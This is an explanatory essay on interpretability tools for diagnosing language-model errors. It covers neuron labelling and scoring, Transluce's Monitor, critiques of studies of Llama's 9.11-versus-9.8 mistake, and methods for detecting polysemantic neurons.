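The sorted list is still long, so the AI linter groups its labels by theme. (In programming, a linter is software that scans code for likely mistakes.) The AI linter first converts each label to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the labels by average linkage. Each label starts as its own group, and the linter repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, stopping at a threshold of 0.6. A label that resembles one member of a group but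 not the others therefore stays out. A language model names and scores each group, and Monitor displays those with at least three neurons and a score of 3 or better.

If a theme looks irrelevant to the question, the user can type a phrase describing it into a steering box. Monitor finds the 500 neurons (about 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons) whose labels best match the phrase, switches them off, and runs the model again. Transluce's best-known demonstration used this procedure on the mistaken claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

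The linter compares the wording of labels, not the neurons themselves, so two neurons with the same function end up in different groups if their labels use different words. It can also group neurons that do different things. Huang and colleagues point out that a first-layer neuron may detect a number while a middle-layer neuron compares two numbers, and "numerical values" would be a reasonable label for either.

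A theme can also appear by chance. Suppose 1% of all labels mention religion, and a user looks at a list of 400 neurons that have nothing to do with the error. The list will contain four religious labels on average, and about three times in four it will contain at least three, which is enough to form a group. A theme is informative if it is much more common on wrong answers than on right answers to similar questions. A user can check this by running the right answers through the same dashboard.

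Two other tools from 2024 start from the model's output. The LM Transparency Tool displays the paths through attention heads and neurons that contributed most to a predicted token. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger helps users investigate why a small language model gave one token a higher probability than another, and lets them switch off components to see whether the difference changes.

### How labels are written and scored

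The basic method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 was given examples of text that activated a neuron and wrote a label for it. A model then predicted the neuron's activations on further text from the label alone, and the label's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automatic labelling to SAE features.

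Choi and colleagues improved the method mainly by making many attempts to describe each neuron. They collected excerpts of up to 95 tokens from a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text, and found the ones that activated each neuron most strongly. They then showed GPT-4o-mini 10 to 20 of these, with the most active tokens marked. Its descriptions varied widely in quality. For neuron 8,883 in layer 31, one description referred to technical information and official documentation and scored 0.01, while another listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86.

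They generated 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the best-scoring ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for each label in the database, and the best candidate won. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. (Choi and colleagues also trained an explainer from Llama-3.1-8B that scored higher, but the labels in the database come from the GPT-4o-mini version, which was faster for them to run.)

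Another model, the simulator, uses a label and an excerpt to predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for no linear relationship. Choi and colleagues calculated it on data that the explainer had not seen, using the 20 excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron and five random ones.

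On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels had an average correlation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activation.

The comparison with the human expert also favours the machine less than it appears to. The simulator had been trained on machine-written labels similar to the ones it was scoring, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the human. But the expert, who was a co-author, tried about three labels per neuron while the explainer had 25 attempts, and Choi and colleagues found that scores rise predictably with the number of attempts. The result therefore doesn't establish that a single automatic label is better than a single human one, but it does support using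 automatic labels in place of hand-written ones, since no one could write 917,000 by hand.

The labels describe each neuron at its most active, which is a more serious problem for error analysis. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with high attribution can have activations below that top range, where the labels may not describe what the neurons respond to. Sorting by attribution, which is meant to find the neurons that matter for an error, can therefore bring up neurons in the range where their labels are least reliable. The interface also showed neurons with Bible-related labels activating on text with no biblical content. Such a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or its label may be wrong.

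### Testing labels against words and behaviour

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. OpenAI had labelled about 300,000 of the model's neurons, but only about 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or higher. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons from this top group, so they tested the method at its best.

Their first test used observation alone. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, and the neuron should have been active on all of them. To test the other direction, Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. This produced two figures:

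- Precision, the share of text fitting the label that activated the neuron, was 0.64.
- Recall, the share of text activating the neuron that fit the label, was 0.50.

A neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, was active on a Wednesday in one sentence but not on a Thursday in another. The combined F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56 over the 300 neurons. Random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero, so the labels carried some information. But OpenAI's score didn't help identify the better labels within this group. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, partly because all 300 scores lay in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1. Even so, a user had no more reason to trust a label scoring 0.95 than one scoring 0.8.

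Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used the five excerpts that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

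Their second test checked whether the model uses the neurons as the labels suggest. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The tester replaces 2023 with 2000, records a neuron's activation, then inserts that value while the model processes the original sentence. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. They selected neurons by label score, at random, or by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words in the test sentences.

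Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Those chosen by number labels did better than random, but far worse than those chosen by measured activity. So useful neurons did exist. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons those were. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

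This result is relevant to Monitor's steering box, which chooses its 500 neurons by label. It may not apply there, because the labels for Llama are newer and the intervention is different. Choi and colleagues scored their labels only on how well they predict activations, so those scores don't settle whether it applies. If an answer improves after steering, the user still needs a matched random control. They could also pick neurons by directly measuring their activity on relevant and irrelevant text, and use the labels only to decide which text to try.

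Vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron for pizza "and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only toppings. In a dashboard, the embedding model determines which foods count, but the user isn't shown how.

### Scores that miss an overly broad label

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open labelling software, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall. A useful score has to penalise both kinds of error.

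*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests existing scores for how well a label fits a neuron. Its introductory example has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the three pets. One such score, IoU (intersection over union), is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

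| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct label, "pet", ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision. Only IoU ranks it above both. A dashboard user who checks that a label fits a unit's strongest examples is measuring recall, and will accept a label that is far too broad.

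Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. Both start from a list marking which inputs contain the correct concept for a neuron. The Missing Labels Test erases each mark with 50% probability, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test marks more inputs at random until there are about twice as many marks, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric should score the altered list lower than the original. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on both real neurons from vision and language models and idealised ones.

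Five of 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The others failed or gave inconclusive results, mostly because they handle rare concepts badly. If a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label fits those 10 plus 10 wrong ones, the label's accuracy (the share of all inputs on which label and neuron agree) is 99.9%, close to a perfect label's 100%, but its F1 score is 0.67. SAE features are designed to be active rarely, so this problem particularly affects them.

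Pearson correlation passes the test when the inputs are a random sample, but many labels are scored on samples that aren't random. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with half the inputs drawn from the top 0.2% of activations and half at random, to imitate OpenAI's procedure. On real neurons, correlation detected the extra marks only 60% of the time, compared with 99.9% on random samples. They also measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons with a known function, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 on the mixed ones.

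Transluce's scoring relies even more on strong activations, using 20 top excerpts and five random ones. Each excerpt contains many inactive tokens, which lower the score of a label as broad as "any word". But they barely lower the score of a label such as "years" for a neuron that detects only one year, because few of them are other years. The average score of 0.61 is therefore a better measure of whether Transluce's labels cover a neuron's strongest examples than of whether they are specific enough. In their own pilot use of Monitor, Choi and colleagues similarly found that steering worked better with precise labels, and they recommend a score based on precision.

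### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Even with a good metric, a neuron can get the wrong label if there is too little data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches a human concept. Both searches can find something that fits the sample by luck, so theory developed for training also applies to labelling.

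Suppose an analyst compares a neuron f with a set C of candidate concepts on n inputs and chooses the most similar one. The generalisation gap is the largest amount by which the sample overstates any candidate's similarity:

gap = max over c in C of [measured similarity(f, c) − true similarity(f, c)].

Here the true similarity is the value the analyst would get from unlimited data of the same kind. If C is finite and the inputs are independent random draws, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ no candidate's measured similarity is wrong by more than r. When accuracy is the measure of similarity,

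r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ).

The formula comes from a standard bound on how far the average of n random draws is likely to be from the true mean. Any of the |C| candidates' estimated scores could be too far off by chance, so the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the candidates. The chosen concept is then at most 2r worse than the best candidate, because its estimated score may be up to r too high and the best candidate's up to r too low.

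With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023 for accuracy. But if a neuron is active on 1% of inputs, a label that never applies is already 99% accurate. IoU avoids this problem, but it ignores every input that neither activates the neuron nor fits the concept. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs do either, n falls to 100 and r rises to 0.23. The chosen label could then be 0.46 worse than the best candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore tightest for accuracy, which fails both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, and weak for IoU on rarely active neurons. To tighten it for IoU, Yan and colleagues suggest collecting inputs until enough of them activate the neuron or fit the concept.

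They also examine whether the label would change with a different sample. Their method uses the bootstrap, which creates many new datasets by drawing repeatedly from the original with replacement. It searches for the best concept in each dataset and combines the results into a set of possible concepts, which contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. If "dog" won in 70 of 100 resampled datasets and "wolf" in 25, an analyst would have good reason to keep both. A dashboard that displayed these sets would show which labels are doubtful. Monitor displays single phrases, so its labels all look equally certain.

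Yan and colleagues worked with vision models, and their conditions don't fit Monitor's labels well. The 25 candidates for each label are a finite set, but Choi and colleagues scored them mostly on excerpts with high activations, which are not a random sample. Neither guarantee establishes that the model uses the neuron in its answer.

### Whether people find errors better with a dashboard

An imperfect label might still be useful if it leads someone to the right experiment, but there is little evidence on this. Transluce reports interviewing people who used Monitor, but it did not run a controlled trial. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter, one reader describes asking Llama how many r's are in "berry". Llama answered zero, and Monitor displayed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader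 suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

The explanation is plausible, and the reader could hardly have guessed it without the labels. But the evidence comes from one question, with no comparison against random neurons. Asking the same model about "bear", which has one r, would help show whether it was now counting letters or had just become more likely to answer "two". People are also more likely to post about a repair that worked than about several that didn't.

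*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a user study with a comparison group, but on a different task from tracing errors. Participants designed chatbots by writing instructions. One group used an interface that compared the model's activations on those instructions with directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and showed the expected personality as a diagram. The other group used an ordinary chatbot interface. The study tests whether people can anticipate a chatbot's general behaviour, whereas someone tracing an error already knows what the model did and needs to find the cause.

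A trial of error-finding could use a planted defect, as Barez proposes for testing tools. One group could use the full dashboard, a second the same dashboard with the labels shuffled among the neurons, and a third only the chat window. If the first two groups did equally well, the labels would add nothing, and any benefit over the chat window would come from switching neurons off and trying again. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, because a readable list of themes makes it easy to settle on a convincing but wrong explanation.

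People still use dashboards without such evidence. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring and steering models, was still adding tools in August 2026. One of its pages for Llama-3.1-8B labels a feature "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". GPT-4o-mini wrote the label, and the page carries the note "No Scores", so visitors have no measure of the label's accuracy.

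Neuronpedia supports scoring, and one of its methods avoids part of the problem with top excerpts. For the *eleuther_fuzz* score, a model uses a feature's label to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage should activate the feature. The passages that do activate it come from several levels of activation, so the score also covers weaker responses. In the other passages, the highlighted tokens are random, so near misses are rare. For the "stop" feature, few of these passages would highlight "stop" without "don't" before it, so a label that is too broad could still score well.

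Other dashboards have closed, including the desktop interface for adjusting Llama-3-8B's features that Goodfire introduced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The company marked the demo and its API as deprecated in February 2026.

Oxford's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a more ambitious use for such tools, but it is a research plan and the system has not been tested. It argues that when a model invents a fact, shows a bias or fails to resist a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards), engineers have few remedies besides filters and guardrails unless they retrain it. The agenda also acknowledges that translating a model's internal representations into concepts people can understand remains difficult.

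## A test case: why a language model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Monitor displays, often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The mistake is convenient to study because the question is short and nobody disputes the right answer. One possible cause is that 9.11 does come after 9.8 in dates, Bible verses and software versions. Transluce investigated the mistake with Monitor in 2024, and Sandoval (2025) studied it again in the same model in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*.

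Some explanations of the error don't involve particular neurons. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes it to the way models split text into tokens. A tokeniser often turns 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares 11 with 9. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than as quantities. A model that stored quantities should confuse 530 with 531 more often than with 930. When they asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, it was not significantly more likely to err when the numbers were close.

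Other evidence suggests that models do represent the quantities but fail to use them. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters picked the larger of two numbers far more reliably than the models could state it. The difficult pairs mixed notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. If the same is true of 9.8 and 9.11, Llama may compute the right comparison before a competing signal overrides it, and switching off the neurons that carry that signal could correct the answer.

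### Switching off the Bible verses

When Transluce asked Llama whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, the AI linter grouped the active neurons into themes that included the September 11th attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Dates and verses could explain why the model ranks 9.11 above 9.8, because September 11th comes after September 8th and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Gravity is linked to 9.8 because it accelerates a falling object at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but that doesn't explain the ranking.

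Transluce then measured Llama's accuracy on 1,280 number comparisons while switching off different sets of neurons.

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55% |
| 500 chosen at random | 54% to 57% |
| 500 chosen for Bible verses | 76% |
| A combined set from several themes | 79% in Transluce's table, 77% in its text |

The unmodified model did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons cut the error rate from 45% to 24%, a net reduction of nearly half, though some answers that had been right may have become wrong. With 1,280 independent questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is about 1.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain a gain of 21 points. The results for the random sets also show that disturbing just any 500 neurons would not have been enough.

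They don't rule out much more than that. Most of the model's neurons are not strongly active on a short question about two decimals, so a random 500 will include few that are. A stricter control would switch off 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions as the Bible-verse neurons but have unrelated labels. Transluce acknowledged that its results would also fit a general reduction in noise, in which switching off almost any active but irrelevant neurons helps the model compare the numbers.

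Transluce's observation about climbing neurons counts a little against that. These neurons were also active on the comparisons but turned out not to matter. Someone looking only at the dashboard could have explained them convincingly, because American climbers grade routes 5.8, 5.9, 5.10 and 5.11 in order of difficulty. The climbing and Bible themes therefore looked equally suspicious until someone intervened on both sets of neurons.

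Transluce also warned that the neurons might be polysemantic, in which case "Bible verses" may not be the function that matters. Neuronpedia has an example from an SAE trained on the same model. One language model labelled a feature "lists and sequences", while another labelled it as a detector of the numbers and colons in Bible-style verse references. This feature is not one of Monitor's neurons, but the same ambiguity could apply to them. If they respond to numbered sequences in general, the error has nothing to do with scripture, and the same neurons should be active on section headings and version numbers. Another useful test would be to ask the altered model which of two verses or software versions comes later. The suppressed ordering, with 11 after 8, is correct in those cases, so the repair may have broken something useful.

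Finally, Transluce found its themes and tested them on the same examples. Trying a handful of themes and keeping the best would not produce a 21-point gain by chance, but the chosen themes may still suit these particular numbers. Testing new pairs of numbers would show whether the same 500 neurons improve comparisons in general.

### Sandoval's eight neurons

To study how the prompt affects the error, Sandoval used three formats to ask Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The chat format wraps the question in the model's official template, the Q&A format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and the simple format only adds "Answer:" at the end. He reports that Llama was wrong in 95% of the chat runs, 100% of the Q&A runs and none of the simple runs.

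If that is right, tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers are the same in all three formats. The contrast is also a good starting point for a search, because any difference between a failing run and a working one can't come from the numbers.

To find the neurons responsible, he calculated a differential activation score at the last token of the prompt:

score = activation(failing prompt) − activation(working prompt).

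He scored all 129,024 neurons in layers 7 to 15 this way and named the eight with the highest scores the "Hijacker Circuit". Neurons that merely detect the format also score high, much as a suspiciousness score can be high for a neuron that merely detects blur. He could have filtered out these neurons by scoring them on chat-format questions that Llama answers correctly.

It is also unclear which prompts he compared. In the appendix on the neuron search, the failing prompt is in the chat format, and the working prompt is supposed to be in the simple format. But the working prompt printed there has a "Q:" and an "A:", and differs only by a line break from the Q&A format, which failed every time. If he ran the prompt as printed, and his error rates are right, the score compares two prompts that both produce the wrong answer.

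In his main experiment on these neurons, he looked for an activation value that removed the error without damaging the output. He replaced all eight activations with the same value α, lowered α from 0 to −5 in steps of 0.25, and generated 20 answers at each of the 21 settings. He then counted how many answers were wrong and how many were incoherent, meaning anything other than a direct comparison of the two numbers.

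A neuron is fully suppressed at zero. Negative values make it push later layers in the opposite direction, although Sandoval describes them as progressively stronger suppression. The values are also extreme. He lists the activations of ten neurons on the "9.11" tokens, and none is above 1.8 in either format, so the model may never receive a signal like −5 in normal use. Incoherent answers at −5 would not be surprising, whatever the neurons do.

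A random control is therefore essential, and the one he planned had a sound design. He reports repeating the whole sweep on eight neurons drawn at random from the same layers. But he gives no results for it, and he gives the rates for the chosen neurons only in a graph, so readers can't tell whether the chosen neurons had more effect than random ones. As a second control, he checked that the chosen neurons were nearly inactive on the question "Who is Nicholas Carlini?". This shows that they don't respond to everything, but it doesn't show that they are specific to this error.

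He also tried steering, using a different scale:

new activation = failing activation + α × (working activation − failing activation).

At α = 1, each neuron gets the activation it had in the working run. He tried values up to α = 10, and none corrected the answer. One reason may be that the neurons' activations hardly differed between formats. In his table, a neuron in layer 14 has an activation of 1.68 in the simple format and 1.80 in the chat format, so α = 1 lowers it to 1.68 and α = 10 lowers it only to 0.60.

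Sandoval concludes that the failure is strong evidence of "irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons causing the error are the same ones the model needs for correct comparisons. That doesn't follow. If eight neurons have almost the same activations in both runs, and setting them to their values from the working run doesn't help, the simplest explanation is that they don't cause the error. If the neurons were entangled, changing them enough to fix this answer would spoil other comparisons. Sandoval would have needed to show that on questions the model normally gets right.

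He also cites overlapping SAE features as evidence that the error is repairable. At layer 10, the failing and working runs shared 16 of their 20 most active features. But two prompts that ask the same question about the same numbers should share most of their features whether or not the error is repairable.

The failed steering doesn't contradict Transluce's result. The steering changed eight neurons, while Transluce switched off 500 at a time and measured accuracy over many comparisons. A signal spread across hundreds of neurons could easily remain after eight of them are changed.

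### The repair at layer 10

Sandoval did correct the error by intervening on attention. Each attention block in Llama is divided into 32 heads, which collect information from different earlier positions in the text. He recorded the output of the attention block at layer 10 while the model processed the simple format, then inserted it while the model processed the Q&A format. He reports that this corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, while doing the same at layer 9 or 11 never worked. Copying a whole layer's activations, including the MLP's contribution, produced gibberish. Copying in the reverse direction, from the Q&A run into the simple run, caused the error every time.

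An effect in both directions is good evidence that something at layer 10 affects this answer, but the 1,000 trials add almost nothing to that evidence. He used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its highest-scoring next token, so the same prompt with the same intervention should give the same answer every time. His confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% would be meaningful if he had tested 1,000 different pairs of numbers, but all of these trials used the same pair.

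Greedy decoding also makes some of his other figures hard to understand. A single prompt should always fail or never fail, yet he reports an error rate for the chat format of 95% in one place and 100% in another. He says he ran each model ten times on the same prompt in a comparison of six model families and sizes. Ten runs can only give error rates that are multiples of 10%, but five of the twelve he lists are 5%, 25%, 85% or 95%.

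He tried only four other pairs of numbers. The table below compares his results with the answers a model would give if it treated the digits after the decimal point as a whole number.

| Pair | Correct answer | Whole-number answer | Llama in the Q&A format | After the layer-10 intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong | Corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Right | Not applicable |
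| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Right | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Right | Not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong | Not corrected |

The error appeared in two of the five pairs, and the intervention corrected it in one. Sandoval nevertheless writes that the intervention succeeds whenever the error appears, in 80% of the tested pairs, and an appendix counts four of the five pairs as successes. That count is possible only if it includes the three pairs in which the error never appeared.

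The model answered three of the five pairs correctly, but it should have failed on all five if it simply compared the tokens after the point. A general habit of reading decimals as dates or verses also doesn't explain its correct answer on 8.7 and 8.12, since 8:12 comes after 8:7. Something about 9.11 in particular may matter, which would fit the September 11th theme, but the model also got the pair with 10.11 wrong. Five pairs are far too few to choose between these explanations.

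His best-known claim is that the repair depends on whether a head has an even or odd number. Supposedly, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads at layer 10 are enough, any seven fail, and odd-numbered heads never help. This would be strange, because a head's number is only its position in a list, and the standard design doesn't treat even and odd positions differently. The claim also conflicts with other parts of the paper. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, and no subset achieves even partial success. One figure shows every even head succeeding on its own, while a table gives a single head a success rate of zero.

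Sandoval explains the threshold with five SAE features that must all be active for a correct comparison. He says each even head supplies two or three of them, so any eight heads cover all five but seven do not. This contradicts his report that every set of seven heads fails. If every set of eight covers a given feature, at most seven of the 16 heads can lack it, so a set of seven can miss it only if it consists of exactly those seven heads. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail.

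He probably didn't test all the combinations he describes. He says he tried every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which comes to about 6.5 million runs. But he also gives a total computing time of four to five hours with one prompt processed at a time, which would require more than 360 runs per second. He presumably tested a sample, but he doesn't say how he chose it.

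His account of where the right and wrong runs separate has a further problem. He reads the model's provisional next token at each layer and finds that the runs diverge at layer 25, where "9" has a probability of 22.2% in the working run and 0.3% in the failing one. He calls "9" the first token of the correct answer, but it is also the first token of the wrong answer, so its probability can't show which answer the model is more likely to give. In the failing run, the most probable token at that layer was "both".

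### Repetition, and the limits of one example

Sandoval posted the paper on 26 August 2025, and there appears to be no revised version or independent replication. He links to his code, but the addresses he gives for stored activations and an interactive demo still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". His university's summary, NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, makes the claims sound stronger. It says the repair improved accuracy by 60%, but the 60% in the paper is the share of the attention pattern that he had to replace for the repair to work. It also says the repair doesn't affect overall performance, which Sandoval did not test.

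Other researchers could easily check the basic findings. The model is freely available, reproducing the effect of format takes three prompts, and reproducing the layer-10 intervention takes a few more. With several hundred number pairs, they could also measure how often the error occurs in each format and test whether Transluce's Bible-verse neurons matter more in the formats that produce the error.

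One well-documented error is enough to disprove a general claim. A single pair of numbers that Llama gets right in one format and wrong in another shows that tokenisation alone doesn't determine the answer. Likewise, one successful repair proves that a repair is possible, but it doesn't show how often the same repair would work on other inputs or whether similar errors in other models have the same cause.

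A larger study of a different arithmetic mistake gives an idea of how misleading one example can be. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) examined cases where a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, in an otherwise correct calculation. They collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models on two tasks. They used 1,000 to choose which layers and activation direction to target, and kept the other 2,253 for testing. They settled on 29 checks before scoring the test cases, and 23 passed.

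In all five models, most of the wrong signs emerged in the last quarter of the network. On the integration-by-parts task, subtracting the chosen direction reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B, while subtracting matched random directions had no such effect. The same intervention reversed almost none in Phi-4, although the error was just as easy to locate there. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 15 of Phi-4's layers wrote the sign redundantly, and that its margin in favor of the chosen sign was much larger. A case study of only one of these two models could therefore have been misleading about whether finding the source of a sign error is enough to fix it.

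## Detecting neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can mislead an analyst about the cause of an error. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to both orcas and printed letters. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a ferry "killer whale" while this neuron is highly active. The ferry's black and white hull or the name painted on its bow may have activated the neuron. If a dashboard labels the neuron "orca", the analyst has no reason to suspect the lettering.

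Switching off neurons to repair one behaviour can also damage others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured this in a GPT-2 model that sorts texts into six emotions. For each emotion, they switched off the 30% of neurons that were most active on it. Accuracy on that emotion fell by 59 to 88 percentage points, as intended, but average accuracy on the other five also fell, by 1 to 30 points. They suspect that polysemantic neurons are one cause. However, switching off 30% of the neurons would probably do some damage whichever ones were chosen, and switching off the same number at random would show how much.

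### Clustering a neuron's strongest examples

Most detectors of polysemantic units work the same way. The analyst collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, converts each one to an embedding, clusters the embeddings and measures how far apart the clusters are. The clusters should lie close together if the inputs are all dogs, and far apart if half are dogs and half are mazes.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this recipe to the last hidden layer of three ResNets. For each neuron they took the 100 images that activated it most and cropped each to the part that the neuron responded to. They computed the embeddings with CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions and gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the embeddings into two clusters, and calculated

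score = (mean distance between pictures in different clusters) − (mean distance between pictures in the same cluster).

A positive score doesn't prove that a neuron has two functions, because k-means produces two clusters whether or not there are two groups. For example, if the embeddings lie evenly along a line one unit long, k-means cuts the line in the middle. The mean distance is then 1/2 between the halves and 1/6 within them, for a score of 0.33. So the analyst has to compare a neuron's score with those of other neurons. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons stood out.

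PURE also splits a neuron into its separate functions. For each example, it uses attribution to estimate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation. If dogs and mazes activate the neuron through different lower-layer neurons, their contribution profiles form separate clusters, and each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". An analyst can then assign a new image to the nearest cluster. For the ferry, this would show someone tracing the error whether the neuron was active in its orca role or its lettering role. Dreyer and colleagues leave uses such as model correction to future work.

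They also evaluated the splits with CLIP. PURE separated the examples better than clustering by the whole layer's activations, and almost as well as clustering by DINOv2, another image model. But no people judged the clusters, and the network under study may represent two pictures similarly even when CLIP doesn't. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so one function counts as two in the score. Conversely, neuron 1177 seems to have three functions, but splitting its examples into two leaves the clusters mixed, so it doesn't stand out as having several functions.

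### SemanticLens and its user study

Several of the same researchers later developed a different score. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, first define the clarity of a set of n embeddings as the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

clarity = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ cos(v_i, v_j), summed over all i ≠ j.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. To measure polysemanticity, they split a neuron's examples into clusters, add up the embeddings in each cluster to get one direction per cluster, and compute

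polysemanticity = 1 − clarity(cluster directions).

They use two clusters throughout, so there is only one pair, and the score is 1 minus the cosine between the two clusters' directions. A cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, so the neuron probably has one theme. A cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 0.8, so the two clusters have little in common.

That 0.8 may not be unusual. Dreyer and colleagues trained several networks on a small subset of ImageNet, and under ordinary training the average score in each was between 0.78 and 0.92. The formula also gives every cluster equal weight, whatever its size, so if k-means puts one stray picture in a cluster of its own, that picture affects the score as much as all the others together.

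Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the score matches human judgement in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants completed 28 tasks, each with two grids of pictures. One grid was a control showing examples from either one clear neuron or two clear neurons mixed together. The other showed the 20 image patches that most activated the neuron under study. For each grid, participants said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers discarded results with less than 72% accuracy on the control grids, which left 85 of 108 results.

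The reported correlations between computed scores and human judgements are above 0.74 across the measures of polysemanticity, clarity and similarity between neurons. The polysemanticity score predicted people's answers better than either clarity alone or an older measure based on how much clarity rises after clustering.

This is stronger validation than PURE had, but the score was based on the same pictures the participants judged. People who saw dogs' ears next to toy windmills would probably report two themes, so their agreement with the score wouldn't reveal that the network responds to one shape in both. The study supports using the score in place of human inspection, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the neuron for two purposes.

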